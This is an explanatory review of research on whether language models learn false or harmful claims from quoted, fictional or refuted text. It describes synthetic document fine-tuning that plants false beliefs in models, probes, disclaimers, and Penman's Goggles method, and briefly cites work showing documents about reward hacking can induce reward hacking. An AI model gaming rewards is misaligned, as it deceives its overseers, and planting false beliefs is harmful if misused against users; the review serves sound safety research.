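# Whether language models distinguish mentioning an idea from endorsing it during training

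## What would it mean for a language model to mention an idea without endorsing it?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, one piece at a time, from enormous quantities of existing writing. Much of that writing contains ideas that the writer does not hold. Journalists quote liars, novelists write speeches for murderers, and doctors repeat rumours about vaccines to correct them. People who read such a correction usually learn that the rumour exists without coming to believe it. Whether training has the same effect on a language model is an empirical question, and the answer matters to anyone deciding whether to remove false or harmful text from training data, label it, or leave it alone.

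The question takes its vocabulary from an older distinction in philosophy between using a word and mentioning it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), a writer uses the word "Jim" in "Jim went to Paris" to talk about a man, but mentions it in "'Jim' has three letters" to talk about the word itself. Philosophers still disagree about how to define the distinction precisely, and a writer can use and mention the same words at once. For example, a reporter who writes that a preacher thinks vaccines "alter your DNA" uses the words to convey the preacher's view and also marks them as his.

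Research on language models needs the distinction for whole ideas as well as for words. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, applied it to replies that people write against hateful or false posts. In one of their pairs, a post calls the COVID vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply repeats the phrase in order to call it inaccurate. To mention an idea, in this wider sense, is to present it without asserting it. The same harmful sentence can appear in four settings:

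- Assertion: a blogger writes, "Vaccines alter your DNA. Keep your children away from them."
- Quotation: a newspaper reports that a preacher told his congregation, "Vaccines alter your DNA."
- Fiction: in a thriller, a swindler who sells fake cures leans over a patient's bed. "Vaccines alter your DNA," he whispers.
- Refutation: a health agency's page reads, "'Vaccines alter your DNA' is a false claim. The vaccine does not interact with DNA."

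Only the blogger puts the claim forward as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion notes that a person can utter a declarative sentence without asserting anything, for instance by reciting a line of poetry for its sound. Philosophers after Gottlob Frege separate a sentence's content from its force, the act of putting that content forward as true. In the fictional case, the swindler asserts the claim inside the story, but the novelist does not assert it. Gligorić and colleagues caution that using harmful language is not quite the same as committing oneself to a belief, because people often express hatred through questions and insinuations that state no fact.

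### What the training loss rewards

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict general text. At each position it gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

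Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or for the writer's attitude toward it.

Suppose a model gives "DNA" a probability of 0.10 after the blogger's "Vaccines alter your". Its loss on that word is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. An update that raises the probability to 0.50 cuts the loss to about 0.7. The calculation is the same for the preacher, the swindler and the health agency, because the word to predict is the same in all four texts. Training on a refutation therefore rewards the model for producing the claim that the page refutes.

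The surrounding text still matters, because the probability of each word depends on the words before it. A page with the heading "Myths about vaccines" may make "DNA" easy to predict, which leaves the model little to learn from that word. The text that follows the claim also differs. The health agency's quotation is followed by "is a false claim", and the model is trained to predict those words too. To predict all four texts well, a model has to track who is speaking and why.

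An update can lower the loss on the health agency's page in two ways. It can make the claim more likely only on pages that debunk rumours, or it can make the claim more likely everywhere, including in reply to a user's plain question. Both changes may lower the loss on that page equally. In pretraining, the broader change presumably raises the loss on other documents about vaccines, so training corrects it. A small dataset in which every document repeats the claim provides no such correction, and the outcome then depends on how the model generalises, which the formula does not determine.

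### Knowledge, belief and disposition

A model may learn several things from the sentence about DNA. It may learn that the idea exists, so that it lists damage to DNA when a user asks what opponents of vaccination claim. It may come to believe the idea, so that it answers yes when a user asks whether vaccines alter DNA, with no story or quotation in the prompt. It may also become disposed to act on the idea, so that when a clinic requests a leaflet for parents, it writes one that steers them away from the injection.

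A model endorses an idea if it asserts the idea or acts on it by default, when nothing in the prompt asks it to. Believing an idea or being disposed to act on it counts as endorsement, but only knowing about it does not. Developers generally want models to have that knowledge, because a model that had no knowledge of a rumour would be poorly placed to correct it.

In people, belief and disposition are closely linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief as the attitude we have when we take something to be the case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that beliefs typically guide action and serve as fixed points in reasoning. For models, it helps to distinguish belief from disposition, because much harmful text makes no claim that could be true or false. A villain's plan to poison a well is one example. A model could believe every sentence about the plan and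 still have no tendency to help anyone carry it out. However, a model's beliefs and dispositions may still affect each other. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents that merely discuss reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task) could raise or lower how often a model did it.

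*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes language models as having a collection of belief-like behavioural tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher could look up. This is a reasonable way to understand "belief" in most of the experimental work. It doesn't require a view about what, if anything, goes on in a model's mind, but it does mean that the answer to a single question is weak evidence of what a model believes.

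### Implanting a chosen claim

Researchers usually study belief in controlled experiments by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where the dimension that the matrices $B$ and $A$ share, called the rank, is small. If $W$ is 8,192 by 8,192, it has about 67 million numbers, while a correction of rank 64 has roughly one million to train.

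Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to study how deeply a model takes in a false claim, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained LoRA adapters, usually of rank 64, on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight assistant model from Meta.

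Belief in the false claims typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Even a rank-1 adapter produced strong belief after ten passes over the data, though it did much worse after one. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the original description, the models did about as well on direct questions but considerably worse on tests that required them to apply the claim elsewhere, so repetition can teach a model to answer direct questions without changing much of its other output.

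Models trained on the synthetic documents alone tended to bring up the implanted subject in answer to unrelated questions. The researchers therefore put a short tag at the top of each synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss, so the model saw the tag as context but was not trained to predict it. Together with the web pages, this greatly reduced the stray mentions while leaving most of the belief in place. So a model can learn to raise a topic mainly after a particular cue and still believe the implanted claim, giving the implanted answer when a user raises the topic without the cue.

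### How to test for belief

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth, which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They implanted 24 false claims that ranged from conceivable news events to blatant falsehoods. The blatant falsehoods, which include the cake claim and an inverse-cube law of gravity, were the hardest to implant. For comparison, they also tried persuasive prompts, which supply the claim in context without changing the weights, and mechanistic editing, which alters selected weights to replace one stored association with another.

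Their first measure is generality, whether a model applies the claim when nobody asks about it directly. For the cake claim they used three kinds of request:

- Downstream tasks: the model writes code for a smart oven, or builds a web page with a baking recipe.
- Causal implications: the model answers a question about something the claim would affect, such as heat safety in a commercial bakery kitchen.
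- Fermi estimates: the model makes a rough calculation from several assumptions. In the example that Slocum and colleagues give in their own summary, it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature.

Another model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers dropped answers that were too ambiguous. SDF and prompting both produced models that applied the implanted claims widely, though less so when the claims were blatantly false. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. Because prompting also worked, applying a claim widely is limited evidence of believing it. A model that is only following a premise in its prompt will use that premise when writing code for an oven, just as a model that believed it would.

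Robustness to challenge separates the two cases better. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text supporting the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models with the claim in their prompt often gave it up, while SDF models mostly kept it, except for some of the blatant falsehoods. The researchers also prompted a model to pretend that a false claim was true. It gave the false answers under ordinary questioning but did poorly at maintaining them when told to scrutinise its reasoning, roughly as one would expect of a model that presents an idea without holding it.

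Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, by extending the reasoning to about 1,200 tokens. In one transcript, the model wrote that 350 °F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450 °F. Belief was not always consistent across tests, however. The model with the false law of gravity used the inverse cube to solve physics problems, yet could identify the law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether that model believes the law, and a study that ran only one of the two tests would have missed the inconsistency.

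The last measure uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes the basic method as finding a direction in activation space that separates true inputs from false ones. A classifier that does this is called a truth probe. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 true and false statements about unrelated matters, then applied it to pairs of statements such as "450 °F" and "350 °F" as answers to the same question. The measure counts a belief as implanted when the probe labels the false answer true and the true answer false. Both SDF and prompting produced this result for most claims, except the most blatantly false ones, so a standard probe also cannot distinguish a lasting belief from a premise in the prompt.

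They therefore built a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then added 20 ordinary facts to make 60 subjects. For each subject, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probe picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. The probe's success does not prove that the model disbelieved the false claims, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words of surprise, and the probe may have picked up on that style. More suggestively, part of what the probe detected was a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. The model may represent some implanted falsehoods more like hypotheticals than facts, even though it states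 them as fact.

Slocum and colleagues also used these measures to check whether disclaimers at the top of the training documents weaken belief. However, they tested isolated factual claims and left normative beliefs, among other things, for later work. The nearest equivalent for attitudes is to train a model on one kind of text and look for changes in its behaviour in less related areas. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports such an experiment with liberal and conservative conversations. The political shift faded as questions moved away from the training topics, but it still influenced the models' behaviour on a separate test of gender bias.

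## Can models recognise quotation, fiction and refutation when they read them?

A model that mistook every refutation for an endorsement would be unlikely to learn from a refutation that a claim is false. Knowing how well models understand a text that is only in their prompt therefore helps us interpret training experiments. If a model understands a debunking page in its prompt but believes the rumour after training on that page, the failure is in how it learned from the page, since it can read the page correctly.

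### Replies to hateful and false posts

Gligorić and colleagues assembled 1,826 pairs of texts to study counterspeech, each with a hateful or false post and a reply that challenged it. On average, the post and reply shared a run of between three and four words. The researchers asked models to answer, with a single letter, whether a text used the harmful language or only mentioned it.

GPT-4, one of the best models available at the time, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It made the opposite mistake on only about 4% of the original posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified 8% of the replies to misinformation, but it also classed half of the false posts as mentions, so its better score on the replies mostly reflects a tendency to label posts as mentions.

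The researchers then asked the models to decide, as a content moderator would, whether a text is hate speech or misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the replies to hate speech and 10% of the replies to misinformation. An older classifier built to detect fake news flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-4 flagged 16% of the replies it had misread in the first task, compared with 5% of those it had read correctly. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that misreading a reply leads a model to flag it, although some replies may simply be hard to classify in both tasks.

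Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without, although quotation marks ought to help. The researchers suggest that people who quote word for word tend to repeat more severe language. The comparison is probably based on few replies, since the corresponding percentages for hate speech are all multiples of one-seventh.

A better prompt prevented many of these errors. It defined the use-mention distinction, stated that mentioning hateful or false language does not make a text hateful or false, gave worked examples, and told GPT-4 to reason step by step. Wrongful flags fell from 8.9% to 1.6% of replies to hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% of replies to misinformation. The share of harmful posts that GPT-4 caught dropped by only two or three percentage points. Because the prompt did not change the model's weights, GPT-4 must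 already have been able to draw most of the distinction but had not done so in the one-letter format. The study had no human readers for comparison, so it's unclear how many of the remaining errors involve texts that people would also disagree about.

### More recent tests

A small test from September 2026 suggests that the strongest models can now make the basic distinction. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote a program that generates sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It produced 163 pairs of sentences that share a subject but need opposite labels. In 72 of the pairs, both sentences contain the same slur, but one directs it at a woman and the other condemns it. A pair counts as correct only if the model labels both sentences correctly. The best of five simple classifiers got 82% of the slur pairs right, while a frontier language model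 made no errors on the whole set.

That perfect score should be discounted somewhat. The sentences come from 40 templates, and a classifier that mostly counts words can do well by spotting terms such as "galat" ("wrong"). Yadav and Bhardwaj also describe the frontier model's result as an "author-model ceiling" and supply separate code for independent tests. Some labels are debatable too. The paper's main example of a use translates as "She was called [slur]", which could equally be a report of what someone else said.

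Models need to recognise more than condemnation, because speakers also attribute claims, hedge them or merely suppose them. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It*, tested 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They took 3,458 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed the falsehood in 19 ways. After each version of this example, they asked the model whether London is the capital and whether Paris is. They counted the model as following the false claim only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris, and they excluded facts it had got wrong without any prompting.

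Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), emotional appeals and citations of an authority persuaded the models significantly more than a random ordering would predict, and hedged claims ("might be") significantly less. Du and colleagues also list reports of another person's belief as ineffective. The models therefore responded to some of the cues human readers use to judge how committed a speaker is to a claim. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less often than smaller ones, but Qwen models were easy to persuade at every size. Instruction-tuned models mostly followed the false claims less often than base models, which have only been through pretraining.

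However, a model that follows a claim has not always misread it. A model that answers yes after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may have understood the supposition and answered on that basis. "According to Wikipedia, the capital of France is London" attributes the claim to somebody else, but a sensible reader would still treat it as evidence. The experiment measures how models act on a claim in their prompt, which depends on both their comprehension and how cooperative they are.

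### Judging how certain a speaker is

Comprehension is easier to isolate when the story determines the right answer. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) gave eight open models 150 short stories of this kind and had them choose the right verb. In one story, somebody hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. If the story rules out red and green, the toy "must" be in the blue box, and if it rules out only red, the toy "may" be there. Despite its title, the study assesses models by their answers, not their activations, and none of its tasks requires a model to tell fiction from fact.

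The four larger models, with 70 to 72 billion parameters, chose correctly between 80% and 95% of the time. The smaller ones, with 7 or 8 billion, ranged from 51% to 72%. Li and colleagues also counted how often a model got both versions of a story right. Qwen2-7B did so for only 2% of the pairs, although it answered 51% of the individual questions correctly. A model that always gave the same answer to both versions would score 0% on pairs and 50% on individual questions, so Qwen2-7B barely distinguished between the versions. Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the eight, got 91% of the pairs right. Adults scored 97% to 100% in an earlier experiment with similar stories, but Li and colleagues did not test people themselves.

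In a second, harder experiment, models read stories in which one character moves an object while another is away. For each story, they had to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt" in eight statements about where the object was, where it is now and where each character thinks it is. The larger models got 61% to 73% of the statements right, and no model got all eight right for more than 6% of the stories. Every model family did better on statements of fact than on statements about a character's beliefs. That weakness matters for fiction and quotation, where a reader has to keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts. The models date from 2024, so the scores are better evidence about small open models, which researchers often use in training experiments, than about current frontier models.

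### Familiar fiction and invented facts

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) examined models' activations as well as their answers in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Their framework, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), compares statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some concern well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", about the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants. Others use made-up names that no model should have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The study covers 21 open models and statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words.

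In the models' activations, statements about known fiction formed a separate cluster, far from true and false statements about the real world. The synthetic statements lay close to the factual ones. Differences in the frequencies of short letter or word sequences did not account for this pattern. The activations therefore contain information that separates famous fiction from fact, but a model could get that information by recognising names such as Bikini Bottom. The statements came without a story or a label around them, so the experiment did not test whether a model would class an unfamiliar claim as fictional because a novelist had given it to a character.

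Dies and colleagues then tested how stable the models' judgements of true statements were. They trained a probe on the activations to separate true statements from everything else, retrained it with the fictional or synthetic statements moved into the "true" group, and counted how many of the original true statements it no longer classed as true. To test the models' answers, they put 100 fictional or synthetic statements at the top of the prompt and asked whether a real statement was true, false or neither. The table gives the share of all judgements about true statements that switched from "true" to something else, pooled across models.

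| Subject | Probe, synthetic | Probe, fictional | Prompt, synthetic | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Uses of medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Synthetic statements were more disruptive than familiar fiction in every row. Fiction did little damage with the probe but a lot in the prompt. After reading the fictional list, models stopped accepting 43% of the true city statements they had accepted without any added text, compared with 59% after the synthetic list. They may have taken a list of imaginary cities as a sign that the questions were no longer about the real world. If so, they recognised the frame but responded to it wrongly. The multiple-choice format also suited these models poorly. Even with no list in the prompt, they accepted only 61% of the true city statements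 and about 40% of the true statements on the other two subjects.

### What a probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can read certain information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses that information. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) treat it as an open hypothesis that models represent whether sentences are true. They treat it as a further condition that this representation helps guide what the models write.

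The gap between what a model represents internally and what it outputs can be large. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on the activations of a model fine-tuned to forecast events. The probes' probabilities were much better calibrated than the model's own forecasts, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. The model's forecasts had left some of the information in its activations unused.

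Training adds a further step, because a frame can shape the model's predictions on a page without confining what the model learns from that page. A simplified calculation shows how. Take one layer that turns an activation $x$ into an output $y = Wx$. A single training step changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g\, x^\top$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. For any other activation $x'$, the output then shifts by

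$$\Delta y = -\eta\, g\,(x^\top x')$$

The change therefore carries over to other prompts in proportion to how much their activations overlap with those of the training text. Suppose a thriller about vaccines produces the activation $x = c + f$, where $c$ encodes the subject and $f$, at right angles to $c$, encodes that the text is fiction. A user's plain question about vaccines produces $x' = c$. If $c$ has squared length 4 and $f$ has squared length 1, the thriller's overlap is 5 with itself and 4 with the question. The question receives 80% of the change, even though a probe could read $f$ without error.

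The 80% is only an illustration, since real networks have many layers and training on other documents can correct the spillover. But the spillover depends on how large $f$ is relative to $c$, and a probe can be accurate as long as $f$ is detectable, so we can't infer the size of the spillover from a probe's accuracy.

Tests of finished models are also weak evidence about pretraining. Early in pretraining, a model can barely produce a sentence, so it presumably learns from a debunking page without understanding that the page refutes the claim. Fine-tuning starts with a model that already has most of its reading ability, so it is the fairer setting for testing whether understanding that a text is quotation, fiction or refutation limits what the model learns from it.

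## Does labelling a claim false or fictional stop a model from learning it?

Researchers have tested this mainly by fine-tuning models on synthetic documents that present a false claim as true, with a warning attached to each one. The model usually learns the claim as true anyway, even though it can identify the warning when asked. Mayne and colleagues named this effect Negation Neglect in May 2026. Some other methods work much better, including training a model to pretend, training it to write corrections, and altering the weight updates.

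### Disclaimers on synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether SDF would stop working on a model that could tell its training documents were fake. They sorted their false claims into four levels of plausibility:

- Events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- Earlier events that are false but conceivable, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.
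- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as the inverse-cube law of gravity.

They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the usual documents with a disclaimer at the top of each. The short disclaimer stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the invented world and pointed out which parts were untrue.

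Both disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims and had little or no effect at the other three levels. Slocum and colleagues also tried more conspicuous wording, announcing that each document was a fake from "Makebelievistan", but this too worked only on the egregious claims. Yet when they asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false.

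The disclaimers may have worked on egregious claims mainly because belief in those claims is fragile in other ways too. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed but used fewer different documents. Belief in the more plausible claims held up after a large cut, but for one egregious claim, going from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%. So a disclaimer might weaken every belief slightly, with the loss visible only where belief was not already near the top of the scale. Either way, the disclaimers visibly worked where they were least needed, since a model has plenty of other reasons to doubt an inverse-cube law of gravity but few to doubt a plausible rumour about a golfer.

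A disclaimer may also add little to what the model could already infer. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate 40 of the documents on each subject for how machine-generated they looked. It rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning, but it still came to believe the claims when trained on them. After training, models rated the documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model had, and for some of the plausible claims, as more realistic than a sample of ordinary web pages.

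The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning (SDF), to give it general knowledge of the technique, before training it on the synthetic documents. The implanted beliefs were as strong as usual.

### Telling a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues also ran the experiment with synthetic chats in which an assistant answers a user's questions as though the false claim were true. A warning at the start of the user's message or the assistant's reply again weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims.

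Telling the model to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers began every training chat with a system prompt, the instructions an assistant receives before the user's first message. It described the invented world, stated that the description was false, and told the model to act as if it were true during the conversation. When tested without this prompt, the models did not believe even the most plausible claims, though they had trained on many answers that asserted them.

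The same approach was less effective with documents. A preamble that summarised the false world and told the model to pretend it was true prevented belief in the egregious claims. It also substantially lowered belief on a test in which the model reads full descriptions of the true and false worlds and chooses the likelier one, but it did not prevent belief in every case.

It's not entirely clear which part of the chat experiment made the difference, because the pretending prompt described the whole invented world while the chat warnings only marked the information as false. The document experiments provide a better comparison, since both the longer disclaimer and the pretending preamble summarised the false world. The preamble reduced belief more, so the instruction to pretend seems to matter. The chat format also seems to matter, perhaps because it gives the model a role it can adopt for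 the conversation and drop afterwards.

The chat result shows that a model can assert a claim thousands of times in training without endorsing it. But this is little help with ordinary text, because novels and debunking pages don't begin by instructing the reader to play along. Slocum and colleagues found that adding such an instruction to documents only partly worked.

### Fictional labels on a smaller model

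Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tested labels on Qwen3-8B. Two long tests used document sets that Mayne and colleagues had written, each with about 10,000 documents. In one set, which includes Reddit threads, the pop star Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The other describes Brennan Reeve Holloway, a fictional dentist in Portland. Penman mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary text and trained LoRA adapters for 656 steps.

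Two shorter tests covered 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects, each from a different field. For each subject, Penman trained a separate adapter for 20 steps on one paragraph and five paraphrases of it.

In the labelled condition, each document had strongly worded statements before and after it that nothing in it had happened. After training, Penman asked the model questions about the claim and had another model classify the answers. An answer counted as resisting the claim if it was coherent and treated the content as false. An answer counted as absorbing the claim if it asserted the claim or built on it, for example by making up opening hours for the dentist.

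Labels improved resistance to the claim only for the mixed subjects, where the share of answers resisting it rose slightly, from 7% without labels to 12% with them. The share was the same with and without labels for Sheeran (22%) and the novelists (1%). It fell from 30% to 0% for the dentist, but this isn't good evidence that labels make matters worse, because the margin of error on the unlabelled result is 20 percentage points either way.

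Some of this low resistance may not come from training. A model that has never heard of Holloway might still make up opening hours for him if a user asks about his practice, and Penman does not report how often the original model resisted such questions. This uncertainty applies most to the short tests. In the long ones, the answers started close to the original model's neutral treatment of the subject and moved towards belief as training continued, and the labels did little to slow this shift.

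Direct questions also don't fully measure belief. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching truthful ones. When asked directly, the eight models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then had the models play Guess the Capital, a game in which factual answers determine which card a player chooses. The false documents raised the share of choices that fitted the false claim by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

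In a second case, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models stopped giving the inflated number of arrests but still stated that police had arrested people for arson. A test of the number alone would have missed this. Neither of their experiments involved labels, but both suggest caution about Penman's scores, which measure what models answer and not how they use the information. Slocum and colleagues tested more kinds of behaviour, and their disclaimers also failed to stop models from learning most claims.

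Neither study shows whether a label would stop the largest current models from learning a claim. Slocum and colleagues implanted claims without disclaimers in model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

### How Goggles changes the weight updates

When a claim is labelled, the model has to infer from the text how to treat it. In Penman's alternative, Goggles, the developer decides which documents are false and passes them, unlabelled, through a separate module during fine-tuning. The module alters the weight updates so that the model learns the content together with an epistemic frame, the stance a reader or model takes towards the truth of a text.

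In ordinary fine-tuning, each step calculates a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would alter the loss fastest. An optimiser (here a standard one called Adam) then uses the gradient to change the weights. Goggles adds a correction to the gradient before the optimiser receives it:

$$\phi_k = \mathrm{Adam}(\phi_{k-1},\ g_k + \hat r_k)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the LoRA adapter's weights after step $k$, $g_k$ is the ordinary gradient, and $\hat r_k$ is the correction. A small network attached to each adapted weight matrix calculates a correction for each token from three inputs: the activation entering the matrix, the gradient arriving at its output, and what the adapter currently adds to that output. The last input allows the correction to shrink once the adapter has learned the frame. The network then averages the token corrections over the document.

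At first the network produces no correction, so Penman has to train it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Penman used Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.5 to generate about 40,000 documents on 4,000 subjects, with around ten questions per subject. Some documents make false claims about real people or things, and others describe things that don't exist. Four of the six document sets by Mayne and colleagues went into the training material too, but not the sets about Sheeran and the dentist.
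2. A copy of Qwen3-8B acts as a teacher. Its prompt contains a source paragraph, a statement that the content is fictional, and the corresponding real fact. It answers each question as though from memory. Asked about a made-up polymer called Crysolene-7, for instance, it gives the polymer's supposed strength and inventor but adds that neither the material nor the inventor is real.
3. A new adapter on the same model acts as a student. It trains on the unlabelled documents while Goggles corrects its gradients.
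4. The student answers the same questions with no document or statement about fiction in its prompt. Penman measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's.
5. Penman changes the weights of Goggles so that its corrections would have brought the student closer to the teacher. The process then repeats, regularly starting over with a new student and new documents.

The distance in step 4 is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

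$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

In this formula, $p_S(v)$ and $p_T(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$. Suppose the question is whether Sheeran won the race, and the only possible answers are yes and no. The teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.05. If the student gives it 0.90, the divergence is about 2.38. If better corrections lower the student's probability to 0.10, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

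A module trained only to reduce this number might produce models that call everything fictional. Penman therefore included ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, for which the teacher is simply the original model without any statement about fiction. The full loss for Goggles, whose weights are $\psi$, adds the two divergences:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \sum_s \left[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{claim}}(\phi_s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{locality}}(\phi_s)\right]$$

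The claim term covers questions about the documents, and the locality term covers the unrelated questions. Penman weighted the two terms equally by setting $\lambda$ to 1. The sum runs over several points $s$ in the student's training.

Step 5 is the computationally demanding part, because a correction made at one training step affects everything the student learns later. Tracing those effects through a whole run would take far too much memory, so Penman replayed two windows of three steps from every 20 and traced the effects within each window. The students' runs were at most 20 steps long at first, and Penman gradually raised the limit to 300. Lengthening them faster or further made the training of Goggles unstable.

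Training one version of Goggles took about 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. A developer can then apply it to new documents without a teacher or any further questions. This produces an ordinary adapter, and the model doesn't need Goggles when it answers users.

### How well Goggles works

Penman trained one version of Goggles with the fictional frame described above and another with a frame about the documents' source. In the second version, the teacher's prompt said that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents to test whether models would repeat false claims. The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the claim, including results for an alternative method and two reduced versions of Goggles.

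| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional labels, no Goggles | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Goggles, fictional frame | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| Goggles, Redwood frame | 99 | 90 | 93 | 98 |
| In-context distillation | 95 | 100 | not run | not run |
| Goggles limited to one direction | 98 | 86 | 26 | 74 |
| Goggles trained only on 20-step runs | 32 | 72 | 49 | 85 |

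Goggles with the fictional frame worked much better than labels in all four tests. The overall rate of roughly 91% in Penman's abstract matches the average over both frames. The fictional frame alone averages 88%.

In the Redwood version, the model cited Redwood mostly when asked whether the content was real, and never on neutral questions. It cited Redwood in 79% of its resisting answers about the dentist and in 10% of those about Sheeran, where fewer of the questions called for it. This is closer to how a person would use knowledge of where a story came from than to repeating a stock phrase whenever one of these subjects comes up.

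Penman also checked for damage to other knowledge. After training on the Sheeran documents through Goggles, the model matched the original model's 70% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It scored 46% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with the original's 43%, a difference well within the margin of error. Answers about real facts surrounding the invented subjects changed barely more than after ordinary fine-tuning, though the Redwood frame affected them slightly more.

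The corrections held up over runs of 656 steps, more than twice as long as any Penman used to train Goggles. Penman describes the frame as persisting under further training that pushes towards the claim. However, the false documents passed through Goggles throughout these runs, so the runs don't show what would happen if somebody later trained the same model on the same documents without Goggles.

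Penman compared Goggles with an older method, in-context distillation. Distillation also has a teacher with a framing prompt, but the student learns to match the teacher's answers during the same run in which it learns from the documents. In Penman's main table, distillation reaches 95% on Sheeran and 100% on the dentist, and Goggles reaches 94% on Sheeran. An appendix gives 90% on Sheeran for both methods. Either way, the two are about equal on Sheeran, and distillation is clearly better on the dentist.

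The advantage of Goggles is convenience, because distillation requires new questions and teacher answers for every subject. Penman did not run distillation on the 74 subjects in the shorter tests, and estimated that covering them would have taken about 1,000 more questions. Distillation may be the better choice for a developer with one important set of false documents.

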